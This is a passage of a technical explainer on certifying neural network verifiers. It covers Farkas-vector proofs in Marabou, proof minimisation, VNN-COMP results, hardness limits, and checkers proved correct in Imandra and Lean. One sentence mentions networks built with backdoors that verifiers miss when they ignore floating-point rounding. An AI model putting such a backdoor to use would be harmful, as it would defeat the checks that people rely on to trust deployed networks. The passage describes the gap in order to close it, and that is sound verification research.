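These have solutions within the bounds, such as x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, b₁ = 1, f₁ = 0, b₂ = 0 and f₂ = y = 0.25. But this solution violates both ReLUs, because b₁ = 1 requires f₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0 requires f₂ = 0. So the verifier has to split, and it ends up with three leaves.

**The first neuron is inactive.** This adds the bounds b₁ ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0. The Farkas vector is (−1, 0, 0), which multiplies equation 1 by −1 and the others by 0. The result is −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0. Since x₁ is at least 2, x₂ at most 1 and b₁ at most 0, the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it cannot equal 0.

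**The first neuron is active and the second inactive.** The active neuron adds equation 4, b₁ − f₁ = 0, and the inactive one adds f₂ = 0. The vector (0, 0, 1, 0) selects equation 3, f₂ − y = 0. Its left side is at most 0 − 0.25, because f₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.25.

**Both neurons are active.** The second neuron now adds equation 5, b₂ − f₂ = 0, and the bound b₂ ≥ 0. The vector is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), so the checker computes

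−2(x₁ − x₂ − b₁) + (−2f₁ − b₂) − 2(b₁ − f₁).

The terms with b₁ and f₁ cancel, leaving −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. The left side is at most −2 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 0 = −2, which is again a contradiction.

These three leaves cover every possibility, so no permitted input gives an output between 0.25 and 0.5.

The multipliers take little computation to find. The simplex algorithm forms new equations only by adding multiples of the original ones, so Marabou can record which multiples went into each. When a new equation turns out to be impossible, the multiples recorded for it make up the Farkas vector.

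Marabou also derives new bounds during the search, often many thousands, and storing a separate proof for each would take too much memory. For bounds that follow from the linear equations, Marabou keeps only one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound improves. Other bounds follow only from the ReLU function. For instance, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input must also be at most 5. Marabou stores each such step in the tree as a *lemma*, with a Farkas vector for the starting bound and the name of the rule applied.

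Bounds like these can replace case splits, as they do in the small network. Equation 1 shows that b₁ is at least 1. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so f₁ is also at least 1. Equation 2 then shows that b₂ is at most −2, so the second neuron is inactive and y must be 0.

### What the checker has to do

The checker reads the query and the proof tree, then works through the tree from the top. Isac and colleagues describe its tasks as follows:

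1. Confirm that the equations, bounds and ReLUs at the top of the tree match the query.
2. At each branching point, confirm that the branches are the two states of a ReLU in the query, and add the corresponding equations and bounds.
3. For each lemma, confirm that it follows from an earlier bound by one of the permitted rules.
4. At each leaf, combine the equations as the Farkas vector prescribes and confirm that the result can only be negative.

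If a dishonest producer left out the case in which both neurons of the small network are active, the checker would reject the tree at the second step. The check does not depend on why the verifier split on a particular neuron. It also requires no division, so rounding errors are less of a problem than in the simplex algorithm.

Farkas vectors also tolerate small errors. If rounding turned the first −2 in the last vector into −1.99, the b₁ terms would no longer cancel, and −0.01b₁ would remain. Because b₁ is at least 0 in this case, that term cannot be positive, so the left side would be at most −1.99, which is still negative.

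The trusted base includes the checker and its list of permitted rules for lemmas. In the 2022 experiments it also included Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies a query before the search begins. Marabou started recording the proof only after this step, so checking the certificate would not reveal a preprocessing mistake. The kernel in the packet-filter system avoided this problem by generating the formula itself from the code it was about to run.

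Marabou's checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. It is simpler than the verifier, but its rounding errors could in principle lead it to accept a false leaf. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes another checker, which uses exact arithmetic and comes with a proof that it is correct.

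Even an exact checker proves a statement about real numbers, but aircraft computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for inputs on which a network's floating-point version violates a property proved for real numbers. Another group built networks with backdoors that verifiers cannot detect if the verifiers ignore rounding. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which ONNX, the usual file format for networks, does not record.

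### The ACAS Xu experiment

Isac and colleagues tested four requirements on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them. The proof trees for these 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, roughly one in 19,000. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the other 16 had a few rejected leaves, but one had many more, possibly because its equations contained very small coefficients.

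A rejected leaf means that the evidence is faulty, but the claim may still be true. To check the claims, Isac and colleagues passed the 77 linear problems to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. It found each one UNSAT in less than 20 seconds. Such solvers are far too slow for whole networks, but a single leaf is much easier because the verifier has already done most of the solving.

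For these 16 queries, the result also depends on cvc5. This adds a large program to the trusted base, and such solvers can have soundness bugs, as Z3 did. Isac and colleagues suggest using a solver that produces proofs and replacing the tree's faulty leaves with those proofs.

Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time. This probably understates the slowdown, because the researchers had turned off the parts of Marabou's bound propagation that could not yet record proofs. Two years later, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production still worked with only some of the program's features.

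Checking a proof took 66.5% less time on average than solving the query. The saving was modest compared with the packet filters, where the kernel checked a proof thousands of times faster than the prover found it. A regulator with a checker would still need a lot of computing time. The main benefit was that the regulator could trust a simpler program than the solver.

### Making the proofs smaller

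Much of a proof is unnecessary, because Marabou stores a lemma whenever it derives a new bound from a ReLU, even if the proof never uses that bound. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to remove the unneeded lemmas.

Their method starts at a leaf and uses the signs of the coefficients in the combined equation to find which bounds the contradiction uses. A positive coefficient means it uses an upper bound, and a negative one means it uses a lower bound. If a lemma supplied one of these bounds, the method keeps the lemma and examines its proof in the same way. It deletes any lemma it never reaches.

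The method can then remove some lemmas that the proof does use. In the last leaf of the small network, the left side was at most −2, but any bound below 0 would have been enough. If a lemma had only raised the lower bound on b₂ from −1 to 0, the method could delete it and use the old bound. The left side would then be at most −1, which is still a contradiction. The method starts with the lemmas that contribute least, so that it can remove as many as possible from a given leaf.

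On six sets of test problems, the best version made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to verification time. On ACAS Xu, the average proof shrank from 302,021 vectors to about 53,000, and the average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8.

The smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. A version that removed only unused lemmas never did, although it reached the five-hour time limit on 29 queries. It proved 107 queries UNSAT, up from 82. The minimiser does not add to the trusted base, because the checker would reject a proof that was missing a necessary lemma.

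Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose shortening proofs by first shrinking the network. Their method removes neurons with similar bounds and replaces their contribution with an interval that contains every value it could take. The certificate combines a proof that the smaller network never produces a forbidden output with a proof that its range of outputs always includes the original network's output.

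Removing neurons can make the network too imprecise for a proof. In the network from the first section, y = h₁ + 0.9h₂ and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the method could remove the second neuron and write y = h₁ + [0, 0.9]. That is too imprecise to prove that y is within 0.1 of |a − b|. In such cases, the method refines the smaller network and tries again. Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and expect shorter proofs, but they have not yet measured the proofs' length.

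### Exact fractions and independent checkers

Writing the multipliers as fractions removes rounding from the checking step. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes certificates of this kind and a checker a few lines long. The linear problem is a list of inequalities, and the certificate assigns a multiplier to each. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. It confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables in the sum cancel exactly, and that the number left on the right side is below 0. The sum then states that 0 is at most a negative number, which is impossible, so the inequalities have no solution.

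In one of Gokavarapu's examples, two neurons have outputs z₁ and z₂ of at most 1/8 each, and a violation would require z₁ + z₂ to be at least 1/3. With a multiplier of 1 for each of the three inequalities, the variables cancel and the sum is the contradiction 0 ≤ 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/3 = −1/12.

Gokavarapu also proves a limit on the size of such a certificate. If a linear problem with d variables has no solution, then some certificate for it has at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities there are. The small network has seven variables, so eight multipliers are always enough. The leaf in which both neurons are active needs six, for three equations and three bounds. An ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs has 610 variables, so the limit is 611 multipliers per leaf.

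This limits the size of each leaf but not the number of leaves, and the ACAS Xu proofs are long because they have many leaves. Gokavarapu's evidence consists of theorems and small worked examples, so the savings on real networks are unknown.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer verifier, built on Marabou, and combines exact checking with larger experiments. The verifier writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that general-purpose solvers also use, so Carcara, an existing checker by other researchers, can check them. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than the verifier, although nobody has proved it correct.

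PICID also uses the proofs to speed up its search. The contradiction in the second leaf of the small network depends on the second neuron being inactive, but not on the state of the first. A verifier that detects this can skip every other branch that assumes the second neuron is inactive.

More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed Carcara's checks. On one query PICID gave an unsound answer, and the proof mechanism identified steps that might have caused the error. Without a certificate, a user would have had no warning of the error from the verifier. As in 2022, the proofs do not cover preprocessing.

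### A proof without an explanation

Unlike the proof tree, a person who understood the small network would say that the first input always exceeds the second by at least 1, so the first neuron is always active. Its output then makes the second neuron's input negative, so the network always returns 0. This explanation also answers many other questions, such as whether the output can be 3 (it cannot) and whether changing the weight −2 to −1 would make a difference (it would not). The three Farkas vectors prove only that this network has no output between 0.25 and 0.5.

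A reader can work out the explanation from the proof when a network has two neurons, but an average ACAS Xu proof has about 13,000 leaves. Each leaf uses a list of multipliers to rule out one combination of neuron states. The verifier chose the splits to finish the search quickly, so they need not correspond to anything a pilot would recognise, such as a slow aircraft approaching from the left. Minimisation removes unneeded steps, but it does not favour steps that a person would understand. An engineer could check every leaf by hand and still not know whether the network estimates when the aircraft will meet or has only learned the shapes of the regions in the old table.

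## How large a network current verifiers can handle

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). In early experiments, a single query about such a network could take days, and some never finished. In July 2025, three programs each settled all 186 queries in the standard ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related queries with time limits, and the organisers run every program on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the best programs have converged on combining bound propagation with branch and bound, and running both on graphics processors.

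### Bounds for two neurons

*Bound propagation* computes upper and lower limits on a network's values, layer by layer, for all inputs in a region. The simplest version uses intervals. In the two-neuron network from the first section, h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a) and y = h₁ + 0.9h₂, with a and b between 0 and 1. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. As before, these limits prove only that y is at most 1.9, although its true maximum is 1, because they leave out the fact that the two neurons are never active together.

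A method called CROWN keeps some of this information by using straight lines as limits. Write d for a − b. Between d = −1 and d = 1, the graph of max(0, d) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, which is (d + 1)/2. This gives three limits:

- h₁ ≤ (d + 1)/2
- h₂ ≤ (1 − d)/2
- y ≤ (d + 1)/2 + 0.9(1 − d)/2 = 0.95 + 0.05d

Since d is at most 1, y is at most 1, which is exactly right. Most of d cancels, which cannot happen with intervals.

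*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how this works in deeper networks. The program starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. A neuron needs these two lines only if it is *unstable*, meaning that its sum can be either negative or positive in the region. For every other neuron, the ReLU function is a straight line in the region, so replacing it with a line adds no error.

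The lower limit can be any line αd with α between 0 and 1, because max(0, d) is never less than αd for those values. CROWN picks α by a fixed rule. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks, to make the final limit as tight as it can. A poor choice of slopes makes the final limit looser, but it is still valid apart from rounding errors.

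### Splitting when the bounds are too loose

CROWN fails to prove the original claim about this network, that y is within 0.1 of |a − b|. To pose the claim as a query, we can add two neurons that compute the distance, g₁ = max(0, d) and g₂ = max(0, −d), and make the error e = h₁ + 0.9h₂ − g₁ − g₂ the new output. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses the same technique on networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its designers built the formulas for the grid's physical limits into the networks because the competition's file format could not express them.

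The true error lies between −0.1 and 0, but the best lines only bound it between −1 and 0.95. The neurons h₁ and g₁ are identical, yet CROWN uses an upper line for one and a lower line for the other, so they don't cancel.

*Branch and bound* handles this by splitting the problem into cases, as Marabou does, and computing new bounds for each case. Splitting at d = 0 gives the two cases of the original proof. No neuron is unstable in either case, so the bounds are exact and sufficient to decide both. In a larger network, the verifier splits again only where the new bounds are still too loose.

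A verifier can also split the range of the inputs, but this is much less efficient for this example. In a square with sides of length s where d can have either sign, the lines place the error between −s and 0.95s, so s must be at most 0.1. If the verifier repeatedly halves the sides of the unsettled squares, the smallest squares have sides of 1/16, and it needs 46 squares of various sizes to cover all inputs.

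Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 parts. Doing the same for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values, would give 2<sup>3072</sup> parts. The French verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. The parts are independent, which suits graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, the program that has won the last two competitions, can process tens of thousands of parts at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

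### What the hardness results rule out

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning one whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this network have a violating input?" is in NP because the input itself is the certificate. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that every other NP problem can be translated into them.

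The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark is an example of such a translation. It starts from logical formulas made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). This clause is false only when p and q are 0 and r is 1. The neuron max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such neuron per clause, the network can output 1 minus their sum, which equals 1 only if every clause is true.

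The network's inputs could also be fractions, so the translation needs a second output to exclude them. For x between 0 and 1, the expression max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The second output adds up this expression for all the inputs, so it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is 0 can therefore decide whether the formula can be true.

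If a verifier could settle all such queries in polynomial time, every problem in NP, including factoring, could also be solved in polynomial time. Almost no researchers expect this, but nobody has proved it impossible.

For certificates, the more relevant question is how long a proof of UNSAT has to be. If every UNSAT query had a short certificate, every formula that cannot be true would have one too, because formulas can be translated into networks. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. Most experts believe that the two classes differ. If they do, then whatever the certificate format, some true claims about networks have no short certificate for any person or AI system to find. This limit also applies to explanations from mechanistic interpretability that a sound checker could use as quick proofs.

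These results concern the worst cases as networks grow without limit, so they don't determine how hard any particular network is to verify. With 300 neurons, an ACAS Xu proof tree could in principle need 2<sup>300</sup> leaves, a number with 91 digits, but the Farkas certificates described in the previous section averaged about 13,000 leaves. Even random formulas can be manageable, as three programs showed in 2025 by solving all 100 in SAT ReLU, which have up to 100 variables.

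A producer can also choose a network that is easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six image classifiers trained for this purpose. With up to 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 robustness queries about them. Training for easy verification lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most accurate of these networks classified 85% correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%.

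### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP in 2025 and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked programs. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted to include, and an extended track had 9. A correct answer, whether a proof or a violation, earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time carried no penalty. On each benchmark, the best program's points were scaled to 100 and the others' in proportion, so a perfect total in the regular track was 1,600.

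α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9, followed by NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3). The winner's results on selected benchmarks from both tracks were as follows:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
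| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| ViT (photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |

The last three had a time limit of 100 seconds per query. Their designers had removed queries that simple bound propagation could settle, so a random sample would have given higher shares.

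In July 2026, 13 programs competed, and the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points and solved 3,164 queries. The share of CIFAR-100 queries it solved rose from 64.5% to 80%.

A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research by several universities.

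Another new program, SuperSimple, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for violations and tries bound propagation, but never splits a query. It found 1,007 violations, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 queries UNSAT, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Even for the small ACAS Xu networks, it completed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

### Why parameter count misleads

VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers in the ViT benchmark. Yet in 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGGNet16 queries, proving 17 and finding one violation, and failed to settle 75 of the 200 transformer queries.

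One reason is that the queries cover regions of different sizes. The VGGNet16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. If only one pixel can change, most sums in the network barely move, so most neurons are stable and need no splitting. The transformer queries let all 3,072 input values change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. No person would notice such a change, but it can affect every part of the network at once.

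Transformers are also hard to verify because they multiply activations by each other and apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. Unlike ReLU, these operations have no finite list of linear cases, so splitting makes the bounds tighter but never exact. The benchmark uses small transformers so that verifiers might handle them. They have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and a simpler replacement for one standard component. These transformers classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

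The transformer queries also exclude the easy cases, so the two percentages don't measure difficulty on the same scale. But other benchmarks also suggest that a larger network can be easier to verify. The TLL networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, and just two inputs. Five of the seven programs solved all the queries about them in 2025. The SAT ReLU networks have at most 35,000 parameters, but PyRAT solved only 59% of the queries about them.

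The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect most clearly. It rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active and outputs z. We can replace it with 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z), which also equals z but contains two unstable neurons. With lower lines of slope 1/2, CROWN can only place the result between z − 0.5 and z + 0.5. Because of this lost precision, the verifier may have to split. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the queries in this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks.

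### The distance to language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The comparison with the vision transformer is more informative because language models are also transformers, but with dozens of layers instead of two or three.

Text also has no direct equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. The safeNLP benchmark avoids this problem by using a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers. Its queries concern two small networks. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises requests for medical advice. For each such sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them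 all. The query is whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these queries in 2025, proving 433 and finding violations for 647. But the proofs cover only the small network, with its 4,000 parameters. The language model that converts the sentences belongs to the trusted base. A user's rephrasing may fall outside the box, and then the proof does not apply. Conversely, a violating point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

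In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, and their colleague Le try to represent sets of activations in a way that would let verifiers handle large GPT models. No benchmark in the 2026 competition requires a proof about a complete language model.

### Verdicts without evidence

Competing programs sometimes disagree, and the organisers usually don't know the right answer. A program that reports a violation must supply the violating input, and the organisers run the network on it to check. If the violation is real, every program that answered UNSAT (no violation exists) loses 150 points. An UNSAT answer needs no certificate and is accepted unless another program supplies a real violation.

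With these scores, guessing UNSAT raises a program's total score if more than 15 in 16 guesses go unrefuted. On the ViT benchmark, whose designers had removed almost all queries with known violations, a program that answered UNSAT every time would probably have lost no points. In 2025 only α,β-CROWN solved any of the queries about the stability of a flying robot's controller, so no other program's answers could confirm or contradict its 68 UNSAT verdicts.

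SoundnessBench tests whether such trust is justified. In 2025 it consisted of 50 queries about a network with 1.7 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team had planted a violating input in each query, designed to be hard for the usual search methods to find, so every UNSAT verdict is false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations. NeuralSAT found 30 but returned UNSAT on 12 other queries, and CORA found none and returned UNSAT on 18.

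These 30 false verdicts nevertheless earned points in the official ranking, which accepted a violation only if it was exact when the organisers reran it. The same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware because of rounding, so a violation found on one machine can disappear on another. Kaulen and colleagues also calculated the results with a tolerance of one millionth, which made more violations valid and exposed more errors:

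| Program | Wrong verdicts, exact rule | Wrong verdicts, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox's errors are unsurprising because it samples inputs and its developer describes its UNSAT verdicts as unsound. NNV answered UNSAT on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, more than any other program could prove, and this set the top score for the benchmark under the exact rule. With the tolerance, 19 of those verdicts were wrong. NNV's score on the benchmark dropped to zero, and the total for the winner, α,β-CROWN, rose from 1,566.9 to a perfect 1,600.

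A tolerance causes problems of its own because it changes the claim being checked. The two-neuron network never outputs more than 1, so the claim "y is at most 1" is true. But it outputs exactly 1 for a = 1 and b = 0, and a tolerant judge would accept that input as a violation. A program that had proved the claim would then lose points for a correct answer.

Under a compromise the organisers adopted in 2026, only an exact violation can refute an UNSAT verdict. A program whose violation misses by at most 0.0001 still gets its points, but rivals lose none because of it. Under this rule, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its violations.

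The reports for both years list proofs for UNSAT verdicts as a longer-term goal, and Marabou's certificates show that verifiers can produce them. Until the competition requires such proofs, a verifier's clean record means only that no rival found a violation in a case it had called UNSAT. Vibecheck, a program largely written by an AI system, had a clean record in 2026. It gave 1,947 UNSAT verdicts, and the competition did not require a proof for any of them.

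## Proving the checker itself correct in Imandra and Lean

With a certificate, the regulator doesn't have to trust the verifier, but still has to trust the checker. Even a short checker can be wrong, as the 26-line one in LEDA was, and Marabou's checker is a C++ program that rounds its sums. If another program were written to check the checker, the regulator would have to trust that program too.

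It is better to prove mathematically, once, that the checker never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can then confirm the argument. We have to trust the proof assistant too, but it can be used for many checkers, and people who use it for other work have their own reasons to look for its faults.

### A checker and its proof in one language

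Remi Desmartin, Omri Isac and colleagues rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. This lets them prove theorems about the program that runs, rather than about an algorithm whose C++ implementation could differ from it. Imandra also computes with exact numbers, so the checker never rounds.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, the program represents each neuron in a query with three variables: its input b, its output f and the difference f − b. An inactive neuron has f = 0 and b ≤ 0, while an active one has f − b = 0 and b ≥ 0. A case split therefore changes only the bounds on these variables, so the equations stay the same throughout the proof tree.

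The checking function starts at the top of the tree and calls itself on each branch. It makes the same tests at branching points and leaves as the C++ checker, but at a leaf it also adds multiples of the bounds to the combined equations, so that in a valid leaf every variable cancels and only a negative number remains. In the second leaf of the small network from the ACAS Xu section, for example, f₂ − y = 0, f₂ is at most 0 and y is at least 0.25. The checker computes

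(f₂ − y) + (0 − f₂) + (y − 0.25) = −0.25.

Any solution would make the first bracket 0 and the other two at least 0, so their sum could not be negative.

### Induction over the tree

The soundness theorem states that if the function accepts a tree for a query, no values satisfy all the query's equations, bounds and ReLUs. The proof uses induction because a tree can have any number of leaves. It shows that the theorem holds for a single leaf, and for a branching point whenever it holds for both branches.

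For a leaf, the proof generalises the argument about the three brackets, which is the easy half of Farkas' lemma.

For a branching point, the proof has to show that the two branches cover every case. Suppose some values satisfy the query there. If b is negative, the ReLU sets f to 0, so the values fit the bounds of the inactive branch. If b is 0 or more, f equals b, so they fit the bounds of the active branch. Either way, one of the branches has a solution, which contradicts the assumption that neither does. In the small network, the two leaves in which the first neuron is active have no solution, so the branching point above them has none. The remaining leaf has none either, so the whole query has no solution.

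This takes a few lines on paper, but the machine-checked proof of the Farkas part alone is nearly 200 lines long. Some of the work concerned details a mathematician would skip. For example, one part of the program finds a bound by its position in a list, while another goes through the list from the beginning, and the team had to prove that the two agree. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version, with proofs of the Farkas part and of some facts about case splits, but not of the full theorem.

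### Slower than the verifier

The team tested the checker on two sets of queries, one about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and one about a network that steers a robot.

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker's average time | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
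| Imandra checker's average time | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as Marabou took to solve the queries, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Rerunning Marabou would have been faster for a regulator, but a poor substitute for checking the proofs, because it would repeat any bug Marabou has.

The soundness proof doesn't slow the checker down, since Imandra checks it before the program runs. The team attributes most of the delay to exact arithmetic and to storing the data in lists. To reach the 500th entry of a list, a program has to pass the 499 before it. The lists also contain many zeros, because each equation involves only a few of the network's variables. A structure that stores only the nonzero entries might be much faster, but the team would have to prove the new code correct.

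The tests also used only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, with Marabou's lemmas turned off. These lemmas are bounds that follow from the ReLU function rather than from the equations. The Imandra checker has code for them, but nobody had yet proved that code sound. Marabou needs the lemmas to handle larger networks, so the proved part of the checker does not yet cover the proofs that a regulator would most want it to check.

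The theorem also takes the query's equations as given. It doesn't establish that they describe the network in the original file or that Marabou's preprocessing was correct.

Extending the proof may now take much less work. Formal verification of software used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A certificate checker is smaller than many libraries. A proof about the checker's compiled code would also remove the compiler from the trusted base. This would prevent the attack that Appel and colleagues feared, in which a false proof exploits a compiler bug.

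### One definition for running and analysing a network

A correct checker can still check the wrong network. The same network may exist as a Python program, as a file that a verifier reads, and as a set of programs on a graphics processor. A proof about the file applies to the running program only if both compute the same function.

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a framework for building networks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A small part of Lean, called its kernel, checks every proof. TorchLean represents a network as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and has one formal definition. TorchLean can evaluate the same graph with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals.

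For the two-neuron network with y = h₁ + 0.9h₂, evaluating the graph at a = 0 and b = 1 gives 0.9 with real numbers and about 0.89999998 with 32-bit numbers. Evaluating it with the interval from 0 to 1 for both inputs gives an interval from 0 to 1.9 for y. Three separate programs would usually do these calculations, and they could define the same operation differently. In TorchLean, a theorem guarantees that the intervals contain every value the network can take in real arithmetic.

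TorchLean treats outside verifiers as untrusted producers of certificates. A certificate from α,β-CROWN, for example, contains limits for each neuron, the slopes of the lines used in its bounds, and the states of any neurons the verifier has split. TorchLean's checker recomputes each step from the graph and rejects a certificate that doesn't match. The search for good slopes, which benefits from a graphics processor, can run outside Lean.

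George and colleagues tried this on 30 queries about networks that recognise handwritten digits. TorchLean's own interval method proved none of them, and its version of CROWN proved 6. An outside program that optimises the slopes produced bounds tight enough to prove 13, but these count as checked results only once the Lean checker has replayed them.

In this experiment, the checker used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, which are fast but Lean's kernel cannot reason about them. The results therefore rely on the computer's arithmetic, like those of Marabou's C++ checker. TorchLean has separate definitions that describe 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, but they are very slow. One step in training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with them, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

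The boundary between proof and trust runs through the whole framework:

| Part of TorchLean | What Lean proves | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | They contain every possible value in real arithmetic | Ordinary floating-point numbers, when a check uses them |
| Derivatives | The method used in training computes them correctly for supported graphs | Operations without a proved rule |
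| 32-bit arithmetic | The bit-level definitions match a model of rounding, except for overflow and invalid results | That the hardware follows the same rules |
| Fast attention methods | The mathematical definition equals ordinary attention | The program that runs on the graphics processor |
| Functions such as the exponential | The steps that use the bounds | An outside library that supplies tight bounds |

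### Gaps between the proof and the running network

A correct proof about a network that uses real numbers can fail to hold when a computer runs the network, because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but not the next one. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, which sum to exactly 1. A computer that adds from left to right rounds the first result back to 16,777,216 and ends with 0, while one that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. A verifier that uses real numbers would prove that the neuron always outputs 1, so it would not check what the network does when the neuron outputs 0.

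Jia and Rinard found inputs on which rounding breaks a verified property, so the problem also arises in practice. George and colleagues also cite Szász and colleagues (2025), who argue that a verifier can be sound for a network that computes with real numbers but unsound for the network as deployed.

File conversion leaves another gap, because verifiers check a translation of the network into the ONNX format rather than the original (Cordeiro and colleagues point this out). One common conversion method runs the network on an example and records the operations it performs. If the program brightens dark images before classifying them and the example is a bright one, the file may lack the brightening step. A proof about the file would then not apply to the original program when it is given dark images.

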